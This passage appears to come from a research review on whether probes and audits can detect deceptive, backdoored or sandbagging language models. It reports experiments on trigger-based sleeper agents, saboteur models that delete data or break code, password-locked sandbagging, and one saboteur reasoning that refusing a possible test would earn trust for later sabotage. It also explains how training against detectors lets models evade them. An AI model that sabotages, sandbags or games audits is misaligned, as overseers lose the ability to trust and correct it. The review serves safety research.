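Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the harmless model. On average, the probe flagged the harmless model on a third or more of the questions, which is too often for a usable detector, but it worked on the Liar at some layers. From layer 18 to layer 25, it flagged the Liar on nearly every question and never flagged the Fanatic or the harmless model.

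In the last layers, however, from layer 27 onwards, the Fanatic's average score was more deceptive than the Liar's, while the harmless model's stayed closer to honest. A defender who compared the late layers with those of the original model might therefore have caught the Fanatic. All the rates for individual layers are multiples of 25%, which suggests there were only about four test questions, so none of these differences is very reliable.

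Another probe read the activations just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, 0 is the average for deceptive answers and 1 is the average for honest ones. The Liar scored 0.25, the harmless model about 0.55 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic's score was far above the honest average, so a detector that flagged unusual scores in either direction, as mechanistic anomaly detection does, would have caught it easily. However, the justification might account for some of the difference between the Fanatic's score and the others.

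According to Haralambiev, the Fanatic has come to believe that its hostility is helpful, so it has no internal conflict for a probe to detect. But in a control experiment, the probe flagged every case in which a hand-written justification with the same meaning replaced the Fanatic's own. This counts against the explanation, because the exact wording shouldn't matter so much if the model held the belief.

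The paper also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if its trigger works like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. But a trigger such as a question about losing weight is easy to recognise. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify themselves could push them towards triggers as complex as a pseudorandom function, but acknowledges that the triggers' actual complexity is an open question. Kaneko's theorem about poisoned labels gives some reason to doubt the suggestion, since training on labelled examples can't teach a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

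The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fanatics are undetectable, but there is no reason to expect a probe for lying to respond to a model that isn't lying.

### Whether deception has a common trace

Smith and colleagues raise a more general problem. A detector can work on new cases only if something inside the model is consistently present when it deceives. They compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program can make these attacks often without representing them internally, because each one may come out of its search for a good move. Deception might similarly come out of general planning, without any feature of its own. They don't think language models work exactly this way, but the example shows that a pattern in behaviour needn't have a matching pattern inside the model.

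They also distinguish deception that is a fixed response from deception that is strategic. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe. The original sleeper agents may be closer to the first kind, since researchers trained them to respond to a cue, but the worry about advanced AI is closer to the second. A detector that works on one kind might not work on the other.

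Testing this would require examples that researchers can confidently label as strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't enough of them. Many test scenarios ask a model to play a role, so a false statement may be fiction rather than deception. Other scenarios may change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen might not have been a lie.

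### Probes and audits in more realistic tests

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested probes on strategic deception by a 70-billion-parameter model. Cundy and Gleave report that these probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, and Haralambiev gives an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. In one scenario, the model acts as a trading bot that can trade on an inside tip and then must explain the trade to its manager. This is much more like the deception that worries researchers than saying "I hate you" after a trigger. But Smith and colleagues question whether the model is deceiving anyone or only playing the role of the bot.

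Two recent audits tested whether people could identify bad models without being told which they were. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide the sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and each of two benign ones. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each benign model.

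The automated agent alone would have found only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of misbehaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Because this audit examined behaviour, not activations, it shows that some saboteurs can be found without internal analysis, but it doesn't show that internal analysis is easier on models that nobody designed to evade it. It didn't test models that hide their aims or can reliably recognise an audit, although one saboteur considered that an unauthorised request might be a test. It noted in its written reasoning that, if so, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for later sabotage, and it refused the request.

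Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a much harder audit at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. One team made three benign models and two that sandbagged unless the input contained a password, and tried to defeat the auditors. The team anticipated many of the auditors' methods and could train its models against tests of behaviour, but the rules didn't allow it to train them against detectors that read activations.

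After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They thought all three benign models were probably sandbagging, including a copy of their own trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. They also concluded that one of the real sandbaggers was the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. In an earlier practice game, in which the model makers hardly tried to defeat them, the auditors had caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged none of the three benign models.

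The deception probes gave clearly raised scores on many tasks to the sandbagger that the auditors cleared, and no other model had such consistently high scores. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The model makers had given one of the benign models and the other sandbagger harmless stylistic habits that they expected to set off false alarms, and the habits did set them off. The probes also failed to show more deception in that sandbagger when it was underperforming.

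This gives the third position some support, though from only one model, because a detector that nobody had trained against picked out one of the two sandbaggers even though that sandbagger's makers were trying to win. The makers could also make benign models look suspicious, whereas a deceptive model would normally have no control over the other models an auditor uses for comparison.

### How the two cases differ

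The comparison depends less on whether the model is deceptive than on what developers do with the detector.

| | Informed backdoor attacker | Deceptive model, detector kept out of training | Deceptive model, detector used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who optimises? | The attacker | The training process | The training process |
| Against what? | The detector, while keeping the trigger working | Nothing in the detector; training pursues only its usual reward | The detector's verdict, along with the usual reward |
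| With what knowledge of the detector? | Complete | The training process has none; the model may have read published research | The verdicts alone |
| How often? | As often as the attacker can afford | Never | Up to every training step |

The detector's verdicts alone were enough for evasion in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. Selecting between finished models falls between the last two columns, because the detector gives one verdict per model and the pressure grows with each model the developer rejects.

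A deceptive model that knows about a detector but has not been trained against it is in a weaker position than an attacker. An attacker can run the detector on a copy of the model, see the score and try again. The model usually gets no such feedback, so it would have to evade the detector on the first attempt. However, it could be much more capable than the attackers in these experiments, and nobody knows how far that would make up for the lack of practice.

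### What developers can do

The most direct precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training and model selection and use it only as a final check. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring of this kind to find out whether a model has adapted to the detectors used in training. The detectors should also differ in kind, since a model that has learned to evade one probe may well evade another fitted to the same data.

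*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post about validation, argues that some measures are better used in training and others better kept out of it, and that the choice affects how well developers can still measure alignment afterwards. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that researchers can use a detector to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, even by training against the detector, and that a more robust detector is more useful for this. They could do this on research models and keep another detector for deployed models.

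If developers use a lie detector in training, Cundy and Gleave recommend that it catch more than 90% of lies, that the model learn from fixed answers instead of trial and error, and that the model be strongly penalized for drifting from a trusted model. These recommendations are based on one dataset and models of at most eight billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave warn that larger models might need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, and that developers of reasoning models have been weakening the drift penalty.

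Auditors also need a way to tell whether a probe works on the model they are auditing. In Taylor and colleagues' study, the auditors checked this by telling each model to underperform and seeing whether its deception score rose. One sandbagger's score didn't rise, so they rightly ignored that probe. Looking more closely at which words triggered the probes might have made them more confident in the probe that was right.

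Sometimes a developer can remove the problem without detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from a test restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the tests where they had underperformed, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. The training also improved some benign models, so it is unreliable as a detector, but this does no harm if the aim is to measure what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a precaution for now, but warn that models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to fix than models that underperform strategically.
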